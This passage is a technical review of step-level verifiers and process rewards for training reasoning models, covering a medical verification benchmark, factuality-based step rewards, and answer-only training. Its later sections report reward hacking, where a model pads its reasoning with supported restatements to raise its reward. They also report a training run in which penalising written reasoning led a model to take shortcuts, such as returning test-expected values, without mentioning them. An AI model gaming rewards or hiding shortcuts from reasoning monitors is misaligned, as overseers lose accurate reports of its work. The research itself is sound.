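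Three language models then voted on the physicians' corrections, and the team dropped 1,600 of 14,981 items because the vote went against the physician. This probably removed some overly strict corrections, but it may also have removed errors that physicians recognised and language models didn't. A verifier model is most likely to miss those errors.

### Opposite behaviour behind similar scores

The table shows results on the flawed chains, in percent. The first verifier is a PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained from Qwen3-8B on 6,870 separate questions with errors produced in the same way. Med-PRM-Reward is an earlier medical PRM, and the others are critics.

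| Verifier | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps flagged | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on this benchmark | 95.2 | 75.7 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.3 | 79.0 | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.1 | 82.5 | 73.7 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | 75.8 | 39.9 | 57.9 |
| Med-PRM-Reward | 39.9 | 83.8 | 56.1 |
| Meditron3-8B | 96.4 | 9.7 | 46.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 15.9 | 85.7 | 39.0 |

GPT-5.4, the best of the 20 critics, caught slightly more wrong steps than the trained PRM but also rejected about a quarter of the correct ones, so roughly a third of the steps it flagged in these chains were correct. The critics on Hard2Verify mostly did the opposite, accepting nearly all correct steps and many wrong ones.

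HuatuoGPT-o1 and Med-PRM-Reward have almost the same PRMScore, but HuatuoGPT-o1 misses most errors, while Med-PRM-Reward rejects most correct steps. A hospital that chose between them by PRMScore alone could end up with either problem.

QwQ-32B flagged 85.7% of the wrong steps but also 84.1% of the correct ones, so its flags carry almost no information. Meditron3-8B flagged only 9.7% of the wrong steps and 3.6% of the correct ones, so a step it flags is considerably more likely to be wrong than one it passes. Meditron has the higher PRMScore, but QwQ has the higher balanced F1, at 26.8 versus 17.6. A verifier that passed every step would have a PRMScore of 38.5, half a point below QwQ's.

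The test format may have lowered QwQ's score. QwQ had to return exactly one label per step instead of a free critique, and its preview version had done much better on ProcessBench. Format may also affect the leading models' scores. On a sample of 800 questions, GPT-5.4 scored 80.6 when it gave each step a validity score instead of a plus or minus, though the sample may also have been easier. Combining five such checks changed the scores of the four models tested by less than one point.

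### Where the false flags fall

The trained PRM passes 95.2% of the correct steps in flawed chains. The sound chains have about 8.4 steps on average. If the same rate held there, and each false flag were independent of the others, the share of sound chains with at least one false flag would be

1 − 0.952^8.4 ≈ 34%

The measured share is 2.0%, or about 130 chains where the calculation predicts some 2,200.

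Clustering within chains can't fully explain why only 2.0% of sound chains contain a false flag. Even if a false flag on one step always came with false flags on all the other steps in the chain, a rate of 4.8% per step would still affect about 4.8% of sound chains. The PRM must therefore flag correct steps less often in sound chains than in flawed ones, and its false flags fall mainly in flawed chains.

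In flawed chains, most of the PRM's false flags seem to come after the first error. The PRM flagged the first wrong step in 92.3% of these chains, and in 89.0% it did so without flagging an earlier step. On average, about two correct steps precede the first error. If false flags occurred independently at the overall rate, the PRM would flag at least one of those two steps about 10% of the time, but it did so in fewer than 4% of the chains where it found the first error.

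Some of these flags may reflect how the benchmark labels steps that follow an error. In one printed example, a flawed chain includes the claim that a man's leg tremor continues when he sits, although in the case description it stops. Two steps based on this claim are labeled wrong, but the resulting diagnosis of Parkinson's disease is not. In another example, the rewritten chain uses a positive tuberculosis test as a reason to suspect a tapeworm infection of the brain, and this step is not labeled wrong either. A verifier that correctly rejected the diagnosis or the tuberculosis step would apparently be scored as raising a false flag.

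False flags near a real error matter mainly to someone who uses the flags to repair the chain. The 2.0% rate applies only to sound chains from the same sources as the training data, and could be higher on hospital notes.

### What the physicians' review added

To see whether the review was worth doing, Zheng and colleagues trained the same PRM on the same questions without the physicians' corrections. The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs.

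| Training labels | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps passed | Sound chains with a false flag | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 76.7 | 94.3 | 2.1 | 86.5 |
| Not reviewed | 70.1 | 96.3 | 5.6 | 84.8 |

The PRMScore rose by only 1.7 points, but the PRM missed fewer errors, and the number of sound chains on which it raised false alarms fell by more than half. PRMScore covers only the flawed chains here, so it doesn't reflect that drop. In the flawed chains, however, the PRM trained without review was more likely to accept steps.

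Physicians from the same group also reviewed the test labels, so part of the improvement may come from learning their conventions, such as how much justification a diagnosis needs. The sound test chains also include steps that a language model rewrote to follow the physicians' corrections, and a PRM trained without review had no such steps in its training data.

### Which errors the trained PRM catches

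The next table counts only the steps that physicians marked with a particular type of error. A step can have more than one type.

| What is wrong with the step | Steps | Flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalculated or altered number | 904 | 97.5 |
| Treats one acceptable method as the only one | 691 | 96.8 |
| Relies on a misleading detail | 1,034 | 95.5 |
| Unnecessary test or step | 2,880 | 94.6 |
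| Circular reasoning | 1,044 | 91.5 |
| Invented finding or history | 3,888 | 86.4 |
| Confident contradiction of the case | 1,411 | 86.3 |
| Too few diagnoses considered | 2,135 | 84.9 |
| Rule for a different kind of patient | 1,264 | 81.0 |
| Mistake about timing | 1,882 | 73.6 |
| Contradicts another step | 1,764 | 71.3 |
| Overlooks a danger to the patient | 1,900 | 68.8 |
| Medical fact replaced with a false one | 7,248 | 67.2 |
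| Missing prerequisite | 1,124 | 53.4 |

A verifier can often detect a wrong number from the step alone. For example, one flawed chain converts a 3.5 mm lesion into 3.5 cm and concludes that it is too large for the correct diagnosis. Rejecting that conversion takes no medical knowledge. But a verifier has to know which drug suits which disease to reject a false claim about it, and a model with 8 billion parameters will lack much of that knowledge.

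Missing prerequisites are even harder to catch. The team gave the model writing the errors an example in which a woman with a suspected blood clot in her lungs needs a scan with injected contrast dye. The dye can damage the kidneys, and her last kidney test was three months ago. The correct chain includes steps to repeat the test and ask about earlier reactions to contrast dye. The flawed chain cites her lack of known allergies as the reason the dye is safe, then proceeds to the scan. It quotes her record accurately, so an evidence checker that compared its facts with the record could pass them all.

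The PRM passed nearly half of the missing prerequisites, but only the count by error type shows this. The PRMScore for chains containing a missing prerequisite was 84.1, close to the overall 86.6, because that score covers every step in those chains.

Training a PRM on examples of an error type helps it detect that type but also produces more false alarms. Zheng and colleagues compared PRMs trained with and without examples of one type, keeping the amount of data equal. Including missing prerequisites raised recall on them by 7.4 percentage points and the share of sound chains with a false alarm by 1.3 points, while the PRMScore didn't change. Including overlooked dangers raised recall on those by 20.2 points and the share of sound chains with a false alarm by 1.6 points.

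### Clues in the planted errors

Like PRMBench's errors, MedPRMBench's may contain traces of how they were made. In the printed example of unnecessary steps, the two added steps propose tests for a boy with seizures, and each step states that its test would add little to what the doctors already know. Two of the printed examples introduce the invented finding with the word "reportedly". One flawed step describes its own source as fabricated, though this may be a paraphrase made for the figure.

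A simple experiment confirms that such traces exist. The team trained a classifier on word statistics alone and showed it single steps without the question or the rest of the chain. The correct and wrong steps had the same length and position. Given one of each, the classifier rated the wrong step as more likely to be an error about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The PRM could learn the same clues, though it doesn't necessarily use them.

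In a second, more worrying experiment, the team replaced each patient's case with an unrelated one of similar length and left the chains as they were, so reasoning about a tremor might now follow a description of jaundice. The PRM's verdicts stayed the same 96.7% of the time. The published figures imply that it still passed at least about 96% of the steps in the originally sound chains, most of which no longer fitted the patient. For overlooked dangers, 92.7% of the verdicts on wrong steps stayed the same.

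Some statements are true for any patient, and there are no valid labels for scoring the steps against an unrelated case. But a verifier that compared each step with the patient's record should have changed far more of its verdicts. The PRM's verdicts seem to depend mostly on whether the chain is plausible on its own, so it might accept a well-written chain attached to the wrong patient's file.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the PRM does more than recognise corrupted machine-written text, because it caught 81.3% of the wrong steps in chains written by experts and 69.1% in those written by models. But a planted error in an expert's chain is a machine-written step among human ones, so its style could also make it easier to spot. Qwen3-8B without the special training showed a similar gap, which suggests that the errors in the experts' chains may have been more obvious.

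Physicians' review didn't remove every defect either. In the supposedly sound version of the jaw-pain chain, two of the four steps read only "Standard processing applied." The related *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* reports that its PRM distinguished correct notes from ones with errors 98.8% of the time. That PRM also learned from planted errors, so its score may partly reflect how the errors were made. *MedPRMBench* doesn't have a set of real model mistakes labelled by physicians, which would be a better test.

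### Between medicine and mathematics

The medical PRM did fairly well on mathematics, although its training included no labels for mathematical steps. PRMs trained on mathematics did worse on medicine. The table gives F1 on ProcessBench and PRMScores on the other two benchmarks.

| PRM | ProcessBench | PRMBench | MedPRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, from Qwen3-8B | 55.3 | 64.3 | 86.6 |
| Medical, from Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2 | 56.1 | 87.2 |
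| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.1 | 65.5 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, trained on PRM800K | 56.5 | 58.3 | 43.3 |

On the flawed medical chains, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught 31.7% of the wrong steps, while the PRM trained on PRM800K caught only 4.7%. Both accepted more than 94% of the correct steps. The team could not reproduce the published ProcessBench scores of three other mathematical PRMs, so it reported no medical results for them.

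Clinical training alone does not seem to teach a model to check reasoning in general. The Llama PRM learned from the same medical data as the Qwen3-8B PRM and did slightly better on medicine, but it did poorly on mathematics. Qwen3-8B was probably good at mathematics already, and the medical training taught it to report errors in the required format. The two mathematical PRMs began as models specialised in mathematics, so they may have known too little medicine to judge clinical steps.

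The medical PRM's PRMBench score also makes its error detection look better than it is. On PRMBench, it passed 97.8% of the correct steps but caught only 24.7% of the wrong ones. The untrained Qwen3-8B caught about 8% with its threshold set to pass a similar share of correct steps, so the training helped. Missing conditions were again one of the medical PRM's weakest categories. Redundant steps were another, with a PRMScore of 52.8, even though the model caught 94.6% of the unnecessary steps on its own benchmark. That difference would be expected if it had partly learned how its training errors were worded.

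### Choosing an answer

The PRM scored high on planted errors but wasn't good at picking answers to medical exam questions. Three models each wrote 64 chains per question, and each chain's score was that of its weakest step. The team compared three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, the answer from the highest-scoring chain, and a weighted vote in which each chain added its score to the total for its answer. These are the percentages of correct answers on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions.

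| Model writing the chains | Majority vote | PRM alone | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.1 | 73.1 | 76.1 |
| Meerkat 8B | 75.8 | 70.1 | 76.0 |
| UltraMedical 8B | 78.0 | 78.8 | 79.1 |

Across MedQA and a second collection, the PRM alone did worse than a majority vote in five of six comparisons. The weighted vote did better than the majority vote in all six, but by only 0.2 to 1.1 points, and only the largest gain was statistically significant.

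When the PRM chooses the single best of 64 chains, one rare scoring mistake can decide the answer. Suppose 40 chains reach the right answer with scores of 0.90 each, and one flawed chain reaches a wrong answer with 0.95. The PRM alone picks the wrong answer, but in a weighted vote the right answer wins by 36 to 0.95. The poor result may also be partly because the errors in these chains were the models' own rather than planted.

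### Steps that are not there

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, a study they revised in 2026, compared missing steps directly with other errors. They used 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short description, and had GPT-4V write a sound chain leading to a judgement. They then left some chains intact and altered each of the others in one of three ways:

- An omission removes a premise or inference that the judgement needs.
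- A contradiction makes one step conflict with another.
- A hallucination adds a detail that is in neither the picture nor the description.

Each of 800 people read one chain and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They flagged 69.0% of the contradictions, 66.3% of the hallucinations and 39.4% of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the intact chains. A confident tone made people less likely to notice errors. People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who read an intact chain.

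Six models that can read images did the same task, and omissions were the hardest error type for all of them. The team then ran five checks on each of 50 chains per error type. On average, a single check caught 100% of the contradictions, 95.6% of the hallucinations and 28.4% of the omissions. The five checks together caught 42% of the omissions, compared with the 81% expected if the checks were independent. The model kept missing the same omissions, so running it more often wouldn't help much.

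*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) found the same weakness in worked solutions. The models it tested passed 78% to 99% of solutions from which the researchers had deleted a necessary calculation. The largest model, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a deleted step. However, the models were asked whether the answer followed, so passing a solution is defensible if a reader can work out the missing calculation from the rest.

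A capable model may overlook a gap because it fills the gap itself. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on definitions with an essential part removed. One definition of a method for managing computer memory omitted the condition that pages are loaded only when a program needs them. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied this condition in its own reasoning, then accepted the incomplete definition. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one model without extended reasoning had rejected. The researchers selected these cases to study the failure, so the cases don't show that reasoning makes verifiers worse overall.

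The wording of the request makes a large difference. Park and colleagues tried three prompts for a model checking their chains.

| Prompt | Intact chains flagged (%) | Omissions flagged (%) | Contradictions flagged (%) | Hallucinations flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a factual or logical error? | 20 | 31 | 75 | 82 |
| Defines the three types of error | 20 | 79 | 98 | 99 |
| Also asks for missing premises | 50 | 90 | 82 | 80 |

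Defining the error types more than doubled the number of omissions detected and added no false alarms, so the 28.4% reflects how hard omissions are to notice without a warning. Asking specifically for missing premises caught a few more but led the model to reject half of the intact chains. Almost any argument leaves something unstated, so a verifier told to look for gaps will find them.

Annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of a sample of altered chains, but Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have considered some of the deliberately omitted steps too obvious to mention. People can also disagree more about what a moral argument needs than about what a calculation needs. Participants flagged 27% of the intact chains when the final judgement differed from the benchmark's, and only 4% when it agreed, so some evidently mistook a judgement they disliked for a flaw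 in the reasoning.

Omissions also seem to be common in unaltered reasoning. When GPT-5.2 classified the errors in chains from six models, omissions were the most frequent type for each model. The paper reports omissions in 56% to 68% of the chains, but elsewhere it says that only 23% of GPT-5.2's own chains contained any error, so the higher percentages are probably shares of the errors found. The counts are also rough, because GPT-5.2 can miss real gaps and flag ones that don't exist.

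The main difficulty for a medical verifier is distinguishing a step the writer left unstated from a check that nobody carried out. A reader can fill in a missing inference but can't work out the result of a kidney test the patient never had.

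## Step verifiers as a source of training rewards

A verifier that overlooks a missing kidney test misjudges one chain of reasoning. But if a developer trains a model on the verifier's verdicts, the model is not penalized for leaving out the test and may leave it out more often. Because training changes the text that the verifier has to judge, error rates measured before training may not hold afterwards.

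The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several chains for the same question, each chain gets a reward, and training makes the better chains more likely and the worse ones less likely. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, the size and direction of the change depend on a chain's advantage:

advantage = (reward of the chain − average reward in its group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

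If the reward depends only on the final answer and all eight chains in a group get it wrong, no chain scores above the group average, and the model learns nothing from the question. Rewards for individual steps can still distinguish better chains from worse ones.

### A reward for every sentence

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, used step rewards to make reasoning models state fewer falsehoods. They had found that models trained to reason at length did worse on tests of truthfulness than comparable models without this training. On HaluEval, DeepSeek-R1 chose the true answer from two options on 51.8% of the questions, compared with 70.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company. Li and Ng read 200 responses to questions that only V3 had got right, and traced most of R1's errors to a wrong reasoning step. Some of the low scores must have another cause, because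 one small reasoning model scored 11.6% on the same test, where guessing would give about 50%. Many of its responses probably contained no usable answer.

Their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), compares each sentence of the reasoning with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence earns 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The 0 matters because an unsupported sentence may still be true. The final answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and

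total reward = answer reward + average of the sentence rewards

Suppose the passages for the Mozart question cover both his life and the French Revolution. The sentence that dates the Revolution to 1789 scores 1, and the sentence that gives the wrong birth year scores −1. The sentence "Mozart was born before 1789, so he was alive in 1789" scores 1 because the passages support it, although the inference is faulty. The average is 0.33, and the right answer adds 1, for a total of 1.33. Deleting the sentence about his birth would raise the total to 2, the same as correcting the year.

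FSPO also adjusts the advantage for each sentence. Training makes a supported sentence more likely even if its chain received a below-average reward, and makes a contradicted sentence less likely even if its chain received an above-average one. Sentences with a reward of 0 keep the chain's advantage.

Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 questions with passages and about 8,000 mathematics problems. For the mathematics problems, the reward depended only on the answer. The table shows scores in percent before and after training. MATH-500 tests mathematics, and the other three benchmarks test truthfulness.

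| Model | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 → 75.5 | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 51.6 → 74.7 | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 33.1 → 68.3 | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 |

These gains include everything the models learned in training, such as how to present an answer. A comparison with ordinary GRPO on the same data better isolates the effect of the factuality reward. FSPO again scored higher on both MATH-500 and HaluEval, though the researchers compared them on only one of the three models. The truthfulness tests score final answers, so they don't show that the steps became more accurate.

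The verifier was HHEM-2.1, a small model from Vectara, and Li and Ng didn't measure its accuracy on their sentences. HHEM-2.1 normally returns a single score for how well a passage supports a statement, so a low score can mean that the passage contradicts the statement or doesn't address it. The entailment model tested on REVEAL had the same limitation and often failed to distinguish the two cases. Some harmless sentences may therefore have received −1, and some false ones 0.

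### Two methods called FaithRL

Two groups developed the idea further in February 2026, and both named their method FaithRL. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies small reasoning models that answer questions from supplied passages. On news articles, the passages supported 67.4% of one model's answers, but only 6% of its reasoning chains had no unsupported sentences.

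One method checks the answer before the steps. If the answer is wrong, the whole chain receives a reward of −1. If it is right, each sentence receives 1 when the passages support it and −1 when they don't. The method also cuts a chain at its first unsupported sentence and has the model continue again from there. Training then compares the two chains, which differ only from that point on.

Nie and colleagues also used HHEM-2.1, but they checked it against annotators' sentence-by-sentence labels for 200 responses. It had a recall of 83.3% and a precision of 86.1%. These figures don't translate directly into misses and false flags, because it is unclear which kind of sentence counts as the positive class. The published F1 of 83.6 also differs from the harmonic mean of the two figures, which is 84.7.

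The table shows results averaged over five collections of questions. In each pair, the first number is the percentage of answers that the passages support, and the second is an F1 score for how closely the answers match the correct ones.

| Training | R1-distilled 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 / 44.9 | 81.3 / 60.2 | 90.1 / 69.3 |
| GRPO, answers only | 77.3 / 38.7 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 81.8 / 69.9 |
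| FSPO | 69.5 / 54.2 | 81.7 / 61.5 | 90.2 / 69.5 |
| New method, HHEM-2.1 as verifier | 79.8 / 62.3 | 83.5 / 65.1 | 91.5 / 73.7 |
| New method, Qwen3-8B as verifier | 76.4 / 60.5 | 76.1 / 62.1 | 83.4 / 67.4 |

The results depend heavily on the verifier. In the last row, where Qwen3-8B was the verifier, both Qwen3 models gave fewer supported answers than they had before any training. Nie and colleagues compared only HHEM-2.1 with human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which of Qwen3-8B's mistakes caused the decline.

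Most of the benefit for the 1.5B model came from the second attempts. Without them, the passages supported 67.2% of its answers, about the same as with no training. This part of the method probably tolerates false flags better. If the verifier flags a sound sentence, the model writes an unnecessary second continuation, but training still compares the rewards of both.

The researchers used a different judge, Qwen3-32B, to assess the reasoning itself. In chains that answered a news question correctly, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the 1.5B model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-32B had supplied none of the rewards, so this drop is better evidence than a rise in the training verifier's own scores would be.

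The other method comes from *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its verifier, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each sentence with a short list of the facts needed to answer the question, so a true but irrelevant sentence fails the check. Training reinforces only the sentences that pass when a chain has a positive advantage, and discourages only those that fail when the advantage is negative.

The answer reward also discourages guessing. In the training questions, the passages sometimes lack a necessary fact, and then the right response is "I don't know". A correct response earns the model's original rate of wrong answers, a wrong answer costs its original rate of correct ones, and needlessly declining earns 0. Qwen2.5-7B began with 59.2% correct and 16.3% wrong on MuSiQue, the collection used for training. With those rates, answering an answerable question pays better than declining only if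 the chance of being right is above

0.592 ÷ (0.592 + 0.163) ≈ 78%

The next table gives percentages averaged over three collections. The remaining responses declined to answer a question that had an answer.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: correct | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Qwen2.5-7B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 30.4 | 67.8 | 16.2 |
| GRPO, answers only | 80.7 | 16.1 | 82.8 | 14.4 |
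| FSPO | 73.0 | 11.8 | 66.0 | 18.3 |
| New method | 84.3 | 9.8 | 82.4 | 7.3 |

Much of the drop in wrong answers came from the new answer reward. On Qwen2.5-7B, this reward alone cut wrong answers from 14.4% to 8.8% but also lowered the share of correct responses to 79.8%. Adding the step check reduced wrong answers further, to 7.3%, and brought correct responses back to 82.4%.

During training, the share of steps that passed the check rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, apparently as judged by the same verifier that controlled the rewards. Gui and colleagues argue that comparing a sentence with listed facts is easier than judging logic, which is plausible but doesn't establish the verifier's error rate. The same Llama model caught only a tenth of the wrong steps in olympiad proofs, a much harder task.

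FSPO did worse in this experiment than in its original one. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored below both answer-only training and the untrained model. Researchers rarely tune a competing method as carefully as their own, and these tests included unanswerable questions. Still, the advantage that Li and Ng reported evidently depends on the setting.

### What random mistakes do

Suppose a verifier gives 1 to every step it passes and −1 to every step it flags. Let m be its miss rate, the share of false steps it passes, and f its false-flag rate, the share of true steps it flags. If its mistakes are random, the expected rewards are

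true step: (1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f

false step: m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1

gap: (1 − 2f) − (2m − 1) = 2(1 − m − f)

With a perfect verifier, the gap between the average rewards for true and false steps is 2. With m = 0.2 and f = 0.1, a true step earns 0.8 on average and a false one −0.6, so the gap is 1.4. When m + f = 1, the gap is zero and the rewards carry no information. When m + f exceeds 1, false steps earn more on average than true ones.

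The formula measures lenient and harsh verifiers on the same scale. The next table applies it to error rates from Hard2Verify and MedPRMBench, as if developers had used these verifiers for training.

| Verifier and benchmark | m | f | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Hard2Verify | 0.213 | 0.056 | 1.46 |
| Specially trained PRM, MedPRMBench | 0.243 | 0.048 | 1.42 |
| GPT-5.4, MedPRMBench | 0.210 | 0.257 | 1.07 |
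| Llama 3.3 70B, Hard2Verify | 0.899 | 0.016 | 0.17 |
| QwQ-32B, MedPRMBench | 0.143 | 0.841 | 0.03 |

As long as the gap is positive, the verifier's random errors slow training but don't reverse it, because they average out over many steps. If the spread of the rewards stays the same, halving the gap means training needs about four times as many steps to distinguish true from false equally well.

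The gap doesn't show whether stating a fact pays better than leaving it out. Suppose a sentence that states nothing earns 0, and the model has a chance p of being right about a fact. Stating the fact then earns p(1 − 2f) + (1 − p)(2m − 1) on average, which is above 0 if

p > (1 − 2m) ÷ 2(1 − m − f)

With a perfect verifier, the model should make a statement whenever it is more than 50% likely to be true. With m = 0.2 and f = 0.1, this threshold falls to 43%, so the model gains by making some statements that are slightly more likely to be false than true. With m = 0.2 and f = 0.4, the threshold rises to 75%, and the model earns more reward by leaving out statements that are 70% likely to be true. A harsh verifier can therefore train a model to withhold true statements even though it still rewards true statements more than false ones on average.

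### Mistakes that training can find

Real verifiers don't err at random, and training reinforces the kinds of false step they repeatedly miss. Suppose a model writes 100 false steps, ten of each of ten kinds, and the verifier passes 10% of them. Each step earns 1 if the verifier passes it and −1 if not. If the misses are random, every kind earns −0.8 per step on average, and training discourages them all. If the verifier instead misses every step of one kind and catches all the others, the overall average is still −0.8, but the kind it misses earns 1 each time.

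Suppose a verifier catches 90 of 100 false steps, and training then removes nine tenths of the kind it catches. That leaves nine of those and at least ten of the kind it misses, so the unchanged verifier now passes at least 53% of false steps (10 of 19), up from 10%. The rate rises further if the reward makes the missed kind more common. A developer who measured the verifier only before training would not notice the increase.

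A verifier can miss a popular misconception that it also treats as true, or it can favor certain wording, since some PRMs' scores change sharply with a solution's presentation. Nie and colleagues saw a model discover such a weakness. Asked which of two films, *Wild City* or *Codine*, had the director who was born earlier, the model repeatedly named the two directors in slightly different words and gave both birth dates without ever comparing them. The sentences earned high rewards because the passages supported nearly everything the model wrote.

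An average over sentences, as in FSPO, invites the same padding, because true restatements raise it while any false sentence stays where it is.

To stop this padding, Nie and colleagues reduced the reward for a supported sentence that closely resembled an earlier one. The first repetition loses 0.2, the next 0.4, and so on until a repetition earns nothing. The penalty applied in roughly 10% to 16% of cases during training, depending on the model, so padding was not rare. The list of necessary facts that Gui and colleagues use also removes the incentive for irrelevant padding, but it only works for questions whose evidence somebody has already worked out.

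A factuality reward also misses faulty inferences, such as the "so" in the Mozart chain. Gui and colleagues examined 14,355 chains from untrained Qwen2.5-7B in which a judge had found the steps consistent with the evidence, and 10.5% of them still ended in a wrong answer. When a chain draws a bad conclusion from good facts, only the reward for the answer discourages it.

### Rewarding only the answer

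Many developers avoid these problems by not rewarding individual steps. Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek made the best-known case for this in their 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, a model whose reasoning they trained mainly by checking its answers automatically. They objected that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to decide whether a step is correct, since models label steps unreliably and people can't label enough of them. They also expected any learned step verifier to encourage reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. Retraining the verifier to prevent this would take more computation and complicate the process. They still considered such verifiers useful for ranking finished answers.

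The padded chain about the film directors supports the concern about reward hacking. The extra computation has been modest, at least for small models. Gui and colleagues' method needed 13.7% more GPU time than answer-only training. Nie and colleagues' method needed 40% more for one model but less for the other two, because it taught those models to write much shorter chains. DeepSeek itself trained a model on a verifier's judgements later in 2025, when Shao and colleagues moved from problems with checkable answers to proofs.

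Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding correct final answers improves reasoning even without step rewards. If sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to lead to the right answer, sound chains earn more reward on average, and training makes them more common.

The calculation for a noisy verifier also applies to an answer check, which verifies whole chains and passes sound reasoning at a rate of α and flawed reasoning at a rate of β. With rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the gap in average reward between sound and flawed reasoning is α − β. On a competition problem whose answer is a three-digit number, α might be 0.9 and β 0.1, for a gap of 0.8. On a yes-or-no question, flawed reasoning reaches the right answer by luck about half the time, so with the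 same α the gap shrinks to about 0.4.

The argument has the same weak point. A particular shortcut may lead to the right answer nearly every time. Its own β is then close to 1, and training reinforces it as strongly as sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that answer rewards can strengthen incorrect reasoning in such cases.

They tested the claim on Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it that another team had trained with answer rewards. Each model made up to 1,024 attempts at problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. When one right answer was enough to count a problem as solved, the original model caught up with the trained one after enough attempts. When the attempt also needed correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts on the 2024 and 2025 exams. The two models differed little on easier problem sets, and the trained model showed no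 improvement on a set with many physics problems.

Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning, and they call it powerful but not infallible. They had it check each chain several times and confirmed some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. Because each problem gets many attempts, a few misses can matter a great deal. If the original model reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning 50 times, and the judge has an independent 5% chance of passing each flawed chain, the problem counts as solved 92% of the time. Such misses would help the model with more flawed chains, which was probably the original one, so they can't easily explain the trained model's lead. The judge could explain part of that lead if it wrongly rejected some of the original model's chains for their less polished style.

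The researchers also repeated the training themselves. Among chains with right answers, the share with correct reasoning rose throughout training. After 180 training steps, the model got nearly all the easier problems right, but a substantial fraction of its solutions to them still contained flawed reasoning. Answer rewards are naturally limited in this way because once every chain in a group has the right answer, all of them have an advantage of zero, and GRPO can no longer favour the sound ones.

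Flawed reasoning behind a right answer can cause errors on other questions. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on unsupported steps in reasoning chains that reached right answers, and two small models got 59.5% and 48.8% of them wrong. These rates are probably inflated, because the team kept the hardest of five candidates for each question. The team also wrote no comparable questions based on supported steps. In the same study, answer-only training made one model's answers better supported but its reasoning less well supported.

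### Reasoning that a reader can check

Even correct steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how answer rewards affect two properties of a chain:

- Causal importance is how much the model's answer depends on the chain. The researchers cut the chain off at successive points and had the model answer at once. If it would have given the same answer from the beginning, the chain made no difference.
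- Sufficiency is whether a reader can get the answer from the chain alone. The researchers deleted the answer from the chain and asked GPT-4o-mini to work it out, once with the question and once without. The chain was sufficient if both attempts agreed.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with answer rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell on 17. In one puzzle, which required applying a series of operations to a grid of numbers, the model improved even as its reasoning chains shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids. On the puzzles where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well, so the reasoning apparently added little to performance.

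The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Wen and colleagues used a model ten times as large and problems that are hard to solve without working through them, so β was probably low. Yu and colleagues used puzzles whose answers a small model could often learn directly. Where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, both of their measures reliably improved. These measures also don't assess correctness, since a chain that leads every reader to the same wrong answer can still count as sufficient.

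Adding a reward for either property improved both and left accuracy about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its chain, but the improvement remained in a stricter test that deleted such copies. On eight puzzles where both measures had been near zero, providing 64 worked examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning brought final sufficiency to about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without them.

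### A penalty for admitting a shortcut

A penalty on written reasoning can change what a model writes about a behaviour without stopping the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall did not mean that it took fewer. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

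A factuality reward also acts on written reasoning, but it depends on whether a statement is true. Suppose a model working on a program writes, "I can't get this function to work, so I'll return the value the test expects." Google's penalty would apply to that sentence, but a factuality verifier with access to the program would classify it as true and reward it. The model can avoid the penalty by taking the same shortcut without mentioning it, but it can't make a false birth year true by rewording it.

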